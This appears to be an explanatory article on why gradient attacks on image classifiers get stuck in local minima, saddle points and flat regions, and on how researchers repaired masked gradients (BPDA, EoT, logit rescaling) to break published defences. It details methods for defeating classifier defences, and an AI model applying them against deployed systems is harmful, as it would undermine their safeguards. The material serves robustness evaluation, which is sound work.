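# Local Minima and Flat Regions as Obstacles to Gradient-Based Attacks on Classifiers

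## How a gradient attack searches, and what can stop it

A gradient-based attack searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. The attack starts with an input that the classifier sorts correctly and changes it in small steps, using the slope of the classifier's scores to choose each step. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this an evasion attack, which takes place after training, and dates the gradient-based form to 2013, when two research groups discovered it independently. The attacker has what NIST terms white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

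Researchers mostly run gradient attacks to measure how well a classifier withstands tampering, and the accuracy of that measurement depends on how well the attack searches. If an attack finds no error, there may be none nearby, or the attack may have stopped at a local minimum or in a flat region before reaching one.

### Scores, probabilities and the margin

A neural network with K classes turns an input x into K raw scores, the logits z₁ to z_K, and its answer is the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

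pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the predicted class stays the same. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. The loss is close to zero when p_y is near one, and it grows without limit as p_y falls toward zero.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example, which is a valid input within a distance ε of the original that the classifier assigns to a wrong class. For an image, valid means that all pixel values are between 0 and 1. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget. Distance most often means the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance (the ℓ₂ norm).

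The attacker also needs a quantity to push on. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit:

m = z_y − max(zᵢ over all i ≠ y)

The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, so the attack tries to push the margin below zero. In many papers the attack maximises a loss instead, which is the same search with local maxima in place of local minima.

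A gradient attack is easier when it only has to reach a threshold, not an optimum. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) requires an objective that is at or below zero exactly when the attack has worked, so a shallow local minimum at −0.1 is as good for the attacker as a deep one. Cross-entropy has a less clear threshold. With two classes, the classifier's answer becomes wrong when the loss passes log 2, about 0.69. With seven classes, the answer can still be correct at a higher loss. For example, if the correct class has probability 0.4 and each of the others has 0.1, the loss is 0.92.

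### The search, step by step

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the usual test. Written for the margin and an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ − α · sign ∇m(x + δₜ) )

Here δₜ is the change made to the input so far. The gradient ∇m gives one slope per pixel, the rate at which the margin would rise if only that pixel got brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, the minus sign moves each pixel in the direction that lowers the margin, and α is the step size. The projection Π limits each pixel's change to at most ε in either direction and keeps its value between 0 and 1. The search starts at the original input or at a random point within the budget.

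Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Each attack used an ε of 0.1 or 0.2, a random start and 20 steps of ε/4 each. These steps can move a pixel by a total of 5ε, which is more than enough to cross the permitted band of width 2ε. Durgule also recorded the first step at which the network misclassified each picture.

Training works by the same kind of descent. As Nicholas Carlini explained in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, training takes gradients with respect to the model's parameters, and an attack takes them with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues put both into one formula,

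min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

in which θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. The inner search is the attack, and the outer one is training against it. The two differ a good deal in size and aim. Durgule's network has about 50,000 weights, which training tunes for a low average loss over tens of thousands of pictures. An attack on it adjusts 784 pixels of one picture, each within a narrow band, until one answer changes.

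Both searches are limited because the gradient gives the slope at the current point but no information about the surface farther away.

### Traps, basins and barriers

Suppose an attacker may change a single feature of an input by an amount δ between −1 and 1, and the margin is

m(δ) = δ⁴ − δ² + 0.3δ + 0.2

At δ = 0, the unaltered input, the margin is 0.2 and the classifier is correct. The slope, 4δ³ − 2δ + 0.3, is 0.3 there, so downhill is to the left. If the attacker descends in small steps, the margin falls below zero at about δ = −0.34 and the attack succeeds. If the attacker continues, the descent settles near δ = −0.77, where the margin is about −0.27.

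When descent starts at δ = 0.2, the slope is −0.068, so it moves right and stops at about 0.615, where the margin is about 0.15. The slope there is zero, the objective rises on both sides, and the classifier is still right. This point is a trap, a local minimum of the attack objective at which the attack has not succeeded. The search has missed the adversarial examples that make up a third of the permitted interval, from −1 to about −0.34.

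A crest at about δ = 0.16, where the margin is about 0.22, separates the two valleys. Such a crest is called a barrier. It also marks the border between two basins, where a basin is the set of starting points from which descent ends at the same minimum. Descent ends in the successful valley from about 58% of the interval and in the trap from the remaining 42%. Escaping the trap would require raising the margin by only 0.07, but descent from anywhere in its basin leads back to the bottom, which is why attackers often restart from several random points.

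PGD's signed steps change the path but not the result. Durgule's ratio gives a step size of 0.25 here. From δ = 0, the attack moves to −0.25 and then to −0.5, where the margin is about −0.14. From δ = 0.2, it moves to 0.45 and then to 0.70, and it alternates between those two points for as long as it runs.

If the budget is reduced to 0.3, no adversarial example exists, because the lowest margin between −0.3 and 0.3 is about 0.03, at the left-hand edge. An attack starting from δ = 0 reaches that edge and stays there, because the projection cancels each further step. The slope at the edge is still steep, but the attacker sees the margin stop falling while still positive, much as the trapped attacker did. The attacker cannot tell from the local slope whether an error lies elsewhere within the budget.

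One way to tell whether a failed attack got stuck or had no adversarial image to find within its budget is to remove the limit on how much it can change the image. The permitted region then contains images of every class, so an attack that still fails must have got stuck. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, ran this check on six published image classifiers built to resist attack, using ten images for each and two versions of an improved PGD. The unlimited attacks failed on at least two of the ten images for every model, and on all ten for one. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a version of PGD with momentum left a ResNet-20 network with 16% accuracy even when every pixel could take any value, whereas a working attack would have reduced accuracy to zero. These results show that searches do get stuck on real networks, but they are weaker evidence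 about ordinary attacks, because an unlimited search can enter regions that a small budget would have excluded.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) adds two signs of a failing gradient attack that can be checked without changing the budget. If a single large step works better than many small ones, the longer search has probably got stuck in a local minimum. If random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient attack.

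The one-dimensional example exaggerates barriers, because the only way past a hill on a line is over it, while an image can move in hundreds or thousands of directions. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, took pairs of images that a network assigned confidently to the same class and measured the loss along the straight line between them. The loss usually rose to a peak in the middle. They then moved the image at the peak at right angles to the line until its loss was low again. For pairs of ordinary photographs, changing pixel values by a few per cent was typically enough to find a low-loss path through the new point. When one of the pair was an adversarial example, the peaks were higher (5.8 on average against 2.3) and the low-loss path needed several bends.

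That is some reason to doubt that a hill on a straight line encloses a real trap. It's not conclusive, because Vrabel and colleagues knew both ends of each path before they looked for it, while an attacker knows only where the path starts.

### Saddle points

At a saddle point the gradient is zero, as at the bottom of a valley, but some directions lead up and others down. For example, suppose an attack can adjust two features u and v, each between −1 and 1, and succeeds when the margin u² − v² + 0.5 falls below zero. If it starts at u = 0.5, v = 0, the slope in v is zero, so the attack moves along u to the centre and stops with a margin of 0.5, although a large enough move along v would succeed. If it starts at v = 0.001 instead and takes plain gradient steps of 0.1 times the slope, v grows by a fifth at each step, and the margin falls below zero at the 36th step.

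A saddle point mainly slows an attack rather than worsening its result, provided that something nudges the attack off the exact line leading to that point, as a random start normally does. The term "saddle point", like most of this vocabulary, comes from the study of training. The textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning*, in Dive into Deep Learning, lists local minima, saddle points and vanishing gradients as leading difficulties in training.

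Many networks use the ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the output of such a network is piecewise affine in its input, forming a surface of planar facets that may still contain local maxima, local minima and saddle points. The gradient is constant across each facet, so the floor of a valley is often a crease between facets, and the slope on either side need not be small. An attack can zigzag across the crease without ever meeting a gradient near zero, so checking for a vanishing gradient will miss this kind of trap.

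### Plateaus

A plateau is a region where the gradient is zero or too small to guide a step. An attacker can get stuck there even if nothing blocks the path to a lower loss, whereas near a local minimum the attacker has a gradient to follow but it leads to the wrong place.

The earlier example turns into a plateau if the attacker works with a saturating function of the margin, one that levels off at both ends:

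s(δ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−100 · m(δ)))

This is the softmax probability of the correct class in a two-class network whose margin is 100 times m. The classifier makes the same decisions as before, and it is wrong where s is below one half. At δ = 0, the original slope was 0.3, and following it led directly to a successful attack, but the slope of s there is about 0.00000006. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, s rounds to exactly 1 and its computed slope is exactly 0. PGD can still use a tiny slope because its sign function keeps only the direction, but the sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays at its starting point.

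Cross-entropy has the same weakness. Its gradient with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes

and when the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0, and both terms fade away. Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. Attacked as it stood, the network had a gradient of zero at almost every pixel, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss achieved little. Dividing all the logits by a constant leaves every decision of the classifier unchanged. It was nevertheless enough to make the same attack far more successful, so the apparent strength had come from the scale of the scores.

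Carlini and Wagner measured the gradient of one objective based on cross-entropy. It averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, about half a million times larger. The target class's logit changed almost linearly along the line between the two, so the flatness near the original image came from softmax.

An attacker can also create a flat region by accident. Carlini and Wagner describe a variant of gradient descent that lets a pixel exceed its permitted maximum and clips it only inside the objective. Once the pixel is well past the maximum, small changes to it don't change the objective, so its gradient is zero and the search can't bring it back.

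### Rugged surfaces

A rugged surface may have steep slopes, but their direction changes over very short distances. The gradient the attacker computes at the start of a step therefore no longer gives the right direction by the end of it. The surface may also have many small local minima, but an attack can fail without getting stuck in one.

The ruggedness of the loss surface depends partly on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Curvature measurements in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) show that, during adversarial training, the surface is more rugged when the attacker can alter only a few pixels, but by any amount, than under the usual kinds of budget. The ruggedness increases with the number of pixels allowed.

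The obstacles also occur together. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning, in which the network picks an answer partly at random and training reinforces the correct picks. They compared one such network with a matching network trained the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. During a PGD attack, the ordinary network's gradient kept a fairly steady direction. Its similarity from one step to the next was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. The reinforcement-trained network's similarity was about −0.2, and its gradient was about six times smaller. PGD left the ordinary network with 5% accuracy and the reinforcement-trained network with 56%.

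Most of that difference came from an obstacle that kept PGD from reaching errors within the budget. When Zou and colleagues tested the reinforcement-trained network on adversarial examples made against the ordinary one, its accuracy dropped to 8%.

Researchers disagree about how often local minima and flat regions stop an attack, and about how strong the evidence from a failed attack is. Mądry and colleagues found that the many local optima around an input tend to have similar loss values, so they think a poor one seldom stops an attack. Athalye and colleagues, who studied defences that spoil the gradient, think a failed attack is usually a sign of a broken search that a better-designed attack can fix. Others hold that some traps and flat regions are real features of a classifier, and that even a well-run search can get stuck in them.

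## The view that poor local optima seldom stop an attack

Experiments in 2017 provide the main evidence that most local optima are about equally good for the attacker. Theorems proved since 2020 partly explain the results.

### A hundred thousand restarts

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to maximise the cross-entropy loss of classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they compared a network trained the ordinary way with an adversarially trained one, which learned from adversarial examples made against it during training.

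Madry et al. first ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image. The loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and restarted PGD 100,000 times on each image, continuing every run until the loss stopped rising. For any one image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. The final losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks, but just as tightly clustered.

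The runs found more than one maximum. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, and the changes that led to them were nearly perpendicular to each other. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two end points, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An attacker at one maximum would therefore have to cross a dip to reach another, but would gain little by doing so.

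If random starts nearly always lead to the same loss, other ways of following the gradient will probably lead there too. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses the gradient of the loss but not its curvature, would find much better maxima than PGD. They therefore called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. A network that withstands PGD should then withstand other first-order attacks. They compared this with cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with realistic computing power. They also saw a parallel with the common belief that training works because a network's many local minima have similar losses.

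Their tests of other attacks fit the conjecture. PGD with 20 steps left an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% accuracy, and an attack with Carlini and Wagner's objective left it with 46.8%. However, both attacks searched with PGD, so the comparison tests the choice of objective more than the search method.

### Why a nearly linear score is easy to attack

One explanation for PGD's success is that a network's scores change almost linearly within the small region the attacker can search. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) trace this idea to a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who supported it by showing that a single gradient step was often enough to fool a network.

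A linear score has the form

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and its gradient is the same everywhere, so there are no traps. To lower the score, the attacker reduces every input value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every one that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

which is the most the budget allows, and a single signed step of size ε achieves it.

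A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 input values. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.031, a common budget for these images. The absolute weights add up to 30.72, so the attack shifts the score by about 0.96. If the signs of the weights are random and the input values are around 0.5, the score is typically only about 0.28, because the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The attack can therefore shift the score more than three times as far as it needs to. Random noise that changed each value by as much as the attack does would typically shift the score by less than 0.02.

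The attacker's advantage grows with the size of the image. With weights of a fixed magnitude, the shift is proportional to the number of inputs, while the typical score grows only with the square root of that number. The calculation overstates the advantage in one respect, because it assumes the signs of the weights are random. A trained classifier's weights tend to match the features of its classes, so its scores can be much larger than 0.28.

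### Theorems about one gradient step

Suppose that a network has a single output f(x), and that the sign of f(x) decides between two classes. If f were linear, moving straight along the gradient would bring it to zero at a distance of

|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, explain that a step of about this length also works on a curved function, provided that the gradient changes little over that distance compared with its own length.

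Bubeck and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with random weights, like those at the start of training, usually meet this condition. For inputs of length √d, where d is the number of input values, the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, while the rate at which the gradient changes shrinks roughly as 1/√d. A step of length around 1 therefore changes the answer before the gradient has turned much, even though the surface may be very complicated farther away. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the step is about 2% of the input's length. With ReLUs, the theorem requires somewhat more hidden neurons than inputs, but not exponentially many.

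Other theorems cover more kinds of random network:

| Work | Networks covered | What finds the error |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* | ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before | Many small gradient steps |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU networks of fixed depth, with a wide range of layer widths | One step |
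| *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) | Two-layer networks with more general non-linear functions in place of the ReLU | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* | Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with fixed depth and smooth functions in place of the ReLU | One step |

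The limits on depth matter because, as Bartlett and colleagues also proved, a sufficiently deep random ReLU network can be almost constant and may then have no adversarial examples.

*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He et al., 2020) proves that, on wide, random two-layer networks, PGD with a small enough budget and step size quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss without stalling at a saddle point. The paper also finds that the maxima are more concentrated when the inputs and the budget are scaled down, and suggests that this partly explains the clustered losses. It can't be the whole explanation, because the maxima in the 2017 experiments were far apart.

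A random network has learned nothing, so these results are little direct evidence about useful classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the one-step result to some trained networks. In lazy training, a very wide network learns its task while its weights stay close to their random starting values. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks in which each hidden neuron's weights have moved by no more than a constant divided by √m, where m is the number of hidden neurons. For a given input, one small gradient step very probably changes the answer of every such network, whatever method trained it.

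The theorem also requires m to be at least about d^2.4 and at most about exp(d^0.24), with unspecified constants in both limits. If those constants were 1, m could satisfy both limits only for inputs with about three million values or more. For small images the theorem is therefore better read as a prediction than as a guarantee, but experiments supported it. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, while keeping the weights close to their starting values. With images scaled to length 1, the networks withstood small changes, but their accuracy under PGD fell to zero once the permitted change was slightly larger than 5/√d.

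### Networks trained to resist attack

The same experiments show where the theorem stops applying. With full-size digits and a permitted change of 0.2, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training produced networks that PGD could not fool at all once the weights could move slightly more than 25/√m from their starting values. The one-step theorems therefore don't cover the networks for which a failed attack is hardest to interpret.

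Measurements on other networks also suggest that adversarial training can make the near-linear picture less accurate. Durgule found that a clothing classifier trained the ordinary way usually failed after the first PGD step, while adversarially trained versions still classified many images correctly after all 20 steps. If the score were linear, the similarity between gradients at successive steps would be exactly 1. At the start of the attack, it averaged 0.76 on the network trained with a budget of 0.1 and only 0.20 on the one trained with a budget of 0.2. On the second network, a step that changed each pixel by at most 0.025 greatly changed the gradient's direction.

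Training against a weak attack can produce a loss surface that stops only that attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. It scored 95% against the one-step attack and 0% against PGD with seven steps. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) reports a similar result for training with fewer PGD steps. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% accuracy against a stronger attack, while a network trained with four had 46%. The loss plotted around one image was highly non-linear after one-step training and smoother after eight-step training.

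These failures count against the idea that one step is always enough. They are weaker evidence against the broader view that poor local optima seldom stop an attack, because longer gradient searches did find the errors.

### "If you can train your model, you can attack your model"

Carlini argued in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that anyone who trains a model by gradient descent must be able to compute gradients that improve it, so an attacker can apply the same procedure to the input.

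The mathematics of a network's first layer gives this some support. Suppose that the layer computes h = Wx, where W is its matrix of weights, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. Then

gradient for the weights = g xᵀ
gradient for the input = Wᵀ g

Both contain g. A designer who made g zero to frustrate attackers would also stop the first layer from learning.

However, training needs a useful g while the network is still making mistakes. An attacker needs one after training, when the network may be so confident that g is almost zero, as on the softmax plateaus described earlier. A designer can also round the pixel values before they reach the first layer. Training doesn't need a gradient through the rounding step, but an attack on the original pixels does. Carlini assumes a model that is differentiable throughout, and acknowledges that researchers have found such evaluations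 hard to do well.

The argument is also stronger against flat regions than against poor local optima. If a classifier can be trained, there is reason to expect a usable slope, but an attack that follows the slope may still end at a point the classifier labels correctly.

### What restarts can miss

The starting point sometimes mattered even in the results of Mądry and colleagues. Their adversarially trained MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly. PGD with 100 steps reduced this to 91.8% with one random start and to 89.3% with the best of 20 starts. The single run therefore missed about a quarter of the errors that the 20 runs found. Runs can end with similar losses even when only some of them change the network's classification.

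Errors that none of the runs found are harder to rule out. A random restart lands in a basin with a probability equal to the basin's share of the starting points. If that share is p, the chance that N independent restarts all miss it is

(1 − p)ᴺ

With 20 restarts, an attack has a 5% chance of missing a basin that covers 14% of the region. With 100,000 restarts, it has the same chance of missing a basin that covers 0.003% of the region, and about a 90% chance of missing one that covers a millionth.

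In a space with thousands of dimensions, a basin can be wide along every dimension and still fill a tiny share of the volume. For example, a box-shaped basin that spans 99% of the permitted range of each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image fills only 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. 100,000 random restarts would almost certainly miss it.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher losses might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them. This is reasonable if the only concern is an attacker who uses such methods, but it doesn't show that the classifier has no errors within the perturbation budget.

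The gap matters little for ordinary networks, where PGD succeeds on nearly every image. On an adversarially trained network, more restarts can make PGD less likely to miss an error, but they can't guarantee that it hasn't missed one. An exact solver accounts for the whole permitted region and can sometimes find an error that PGD missed.

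## The view that a failed attack usually means a broken search

A defence can stop a gradient attack without removing any adversarial examples if it makes the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues studied a special case, called obfuscated gradients, where the design of the defence guarantees a bad gradient. When the gradient is masked, high accuracy under attack is poor evidence that the classifier makes few errors within the perturbation budget, and an attacker who repairs the gradient will probably find more. The main support for this view is a long series of defences that looked strong until somebody fixed the attack.

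### Three ways to spoil a gradient, and their repairs

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that isn't differentiable. For example, it may round the pixel values before passing the image to an ordinary classifier. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and the attacker is on a plateau.

The repair is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the network to get the scores, and the backward pass works from the scores back to the input, multiplying together the derivatives of the layers. BPDA leaves the forward pass alone. On the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of the troublesome layer with that of a smooth function that behaves in much the same way. If the defence g barely alters an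 image, so that g(x) ≈ x, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1. The attacker then uses

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Suppose a defence rounds a single input x to one decimal place, giving g(x), and the margin is 0.45 − g(x). At x = 0.43, the rounded value is 0.4, the margin is 0.05, and the true slope is zero. BPDA ignores the rounding when it computes the slope and gets −1, so the attacker raises x. A step of 0.03 takes x to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5, and the margin falls to −0.05.

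Because the stand-in gradient is slightly wrong, the attack may need more steps. The attack also has to keep the real layer in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another.

Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run, such as resizing the image or switching off some of the neurons. A gradient from one run fits only the choices made in that run. The repair, Expectation over Transformation (EoT), is to attack the average margin over the random transformations t:

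∇ E[m(t(x))] = E[∇m(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇m(tᵢ(x))

At each step the attacker draws k random transformations and averages their gradients. The random parts tend to cancel, so the noise in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Athalye and colleagues found that k = 10 was enough against a defence that switched off neurons at random.

Another defence resized a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width of up to 330 pixels and placed it at random in a 331-pixel frame. That allows 12,528 combinations, and the designers considered it computationally impossible to attack a larger selection of them. EoT needs only a sample of these combinations at each step, and it cut accuracy from 32.8%, the lowest the designers had reached, to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

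Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds an image through a long chain of computations. If each of 100 rounds halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each round multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. An attacker can avoid this by searching over a different variable z, with x = h(z), where h produces only images that the defence g leaves unchanged. Since g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can skip the long computation and differentiate only f(h(z)), where f is the classifier. For example, some defences replace each image with the closest one that an image generator can produce, so the attacker can search among the generator's images.

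### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a mathematical proof.

| Defence | Fault in the gradient | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | 0% |
| Image transformations such as compression and cropping | Shattered, in some cases also stochastic | 0% |
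| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | 5% |
| Random pruning of neurons | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | 15% |

The defences used different datasets and budgets, so the rows are not a ranking. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks fully defeated six of these and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN, which uses an image generator as described above. Some of the generator's images were adversarial examples, and a perfect version of the defence would have left them unchanged. The real version searched imperfectly for the closest generator image and altered many of them, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead and succeeded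 on 45% of images.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, so that a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers attacked it with a version of PGD adapted to such rows, which left an ordinarily trained network with 50% accuracy, while BPDA reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The designers also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without any encoding, because the combined network was trained against the weaker attack and learned to resist only that attack.

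The designers' own results already suggested that the direct attack was searching badly. With full knowledge of the combined network, it left accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, and Athalye and colleagues list such a result among their signs of a bad gradient, along with an attack that doesn't improve when its budget increases.

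Seven out of nine is good evidence that broken searches were common among the defences of the time. But Athalye and colleagues could not push the accuracy of the other two, both forms of adversarial training, below what their designers had claimed. Either attacks on networks of that kind fail for some other reason, or the search was broken in a way that nobody had found how to repair.

### When confidence rounds the gradient to zero

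Defensive distillation, an earlier defence, makes a network so confident that its gradient disappears, although it involves no rounding or randomness. The designer first trains a network with all its logits divided by a "temperature" T before the softmax. The designer then uses that network's probabilities as labels to train a second network at the same temperature, and removes the division when the second network goes into use.

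Training pushes the network toward confident answers despite the division, so its logits grow about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on a classifier of handwritten digits with T = 100. The logits' absolute values added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and to 482 in the distilled one.

Suppose that a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.75 during training at T = 100. The divided logits then differ by log 3, or about 1.1, so the undivided logits differ by about 110. Once the division is gone, the wrong class has a probability of

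exp(−110) / (1 + exp(−110)) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this wrong-class probability as zero and the correct class's probability as one. Both terms of the cross-entropy gradient are then exactly zero, and PGD can't change the input.

The correct class's term, which contains p_y − 1, rounds to zero at a gap of about 17, while the wrong class's term rounds to zero only at about 104, because 32-bit floating-point numbers are much more widely spaced near one than near zero. Between those gaps, an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient can still raise the wrong class's logit, but the gradient no longer contains any information about how to lower the correct one.

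An attack on the margin avoids the problem because its gradient contains no probabilities, so a large gap doesn't shrink it. The gradient is ∇z_y − ∇z_w, where w is the wrong class. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses the same remedy against image-captioning systems, with a loss whose slope in the target word's logit stays at −1 until that logit is the highest.

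Carlini and Wagner restored the gradient by dividing the logits by T again during the attack. An existing attack, which had to make the network choose a particular wrong digit by changing a limited number of pixels, had succeeded on 0.45% of images. With the division and two smaller changes, it succeeded on 96.4%, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, so distillation had given no protection.

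An attack that uses logits can still fail. The existing attack, as first published, already used the gradients of the logits, but it added up the changes in all the wrong classes. A change from −40 to −20 in the logit of a very unlikely class could therefore outweigh a useful change in the logit of a much likelier one. Distillation made this problem worse by making the logits larger. The margin avoids it by comparing the correct class only with the wrong class that has the highest logit.

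### Six failures that a program can detect

Pintor and colleagues collected the known ways a gradient attack can fail, added two, and gave each one an indicator that a program can check.

| What goes wrong | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradient | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | BPDA |
| Stochastic or noisy gradient | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very close to the input | EoT |
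| Faulty attack code | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that the classifier gets right | Return the best point found |
| Search that stops too early | The last ten steps bring at least 1% of the total improvement | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack that ignores part of the defence | The result fools a simplified copy of the classifier but not the real one | Include the missing part in the attack |
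| Misclassification out of reach | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Use a different objective |

Pintor and colleagues found the faulty code in the PGD implementations of the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks. Each implementation could reach an adversarial example, move off it, and report a failure.

They then repeated the original evaluations of seven defences, most of them already known to be weak, on 100 test images each. They reported robust accuracy, the share of images that a classifier still gets right under attack. For defensive distillation, they fixed the attack by targeting the logits, and robust accuracy fell from 95% to 1%.

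The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer, so a tiny change to the image can alter which ones it keeps and make the loss jump. Within a distance of 0.001 from an image, the loss changed by 41% on average, compared with 0.06% for an adversarially trained network. The original attack had also found adversarial examples for 23% of the images and then discarded them. Pintor and colleagues averaged the loss over 2,000 random points near the image, kept the best result and took more steps, which reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. The search still had not converged for 6% of the images, so the true figure may be lower.

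The fault was much simpler for ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks trained to differ from one another. Its original evaluation used an attack with ten steps of 0.003 and a budget of 0.031, so an attack starting from the original image couldn't reach the edge of the permitted region. With 100 steps, robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

The repaired attacks brought robust accuracy to 9% or less for all seven defences. One of them, a detector called deep neural rejection, had never been broken before, and its robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

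### When even an unlimited attack fails

The sixth indicator is the most relevant to traps, because it can fire when the gradient exists, the code is correct and the search has converged. Pintor and colleagues think the cause is then a bad local minimum, possibly a flat one. But the indicator can also fire for simpler reasons. On defensive distillation it fired for all ten images checked, because the gradient was zero. On the ensemble it fired for three of ten, because the attack could not move far enough in ten tiny steps, and it stopped firing when the number of steps increased.

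Those explanations don't fit the six published classifiers mentioned earlier, on which unlimited attacks also failed. None of the other five indicators fired on any of them. Five of the models, by Carmon, Sehwag, Wu, Ding and Rebuffi and their colleagues, had robust accuracies between 47% and 65%. The sixth, by Stutz and colleagues, had a robust accuracy of 90% and was the one on which the unlimited attacks failed every time.

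Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable and that a different objective might improve them. They did not build an attack that uses one, so their experiment doesn't show whether the six figures would fall, or by how much. The case for a broken search is much weaker for these six than for the seven defences whose errors they found.

### A defence that became more accurate under attack

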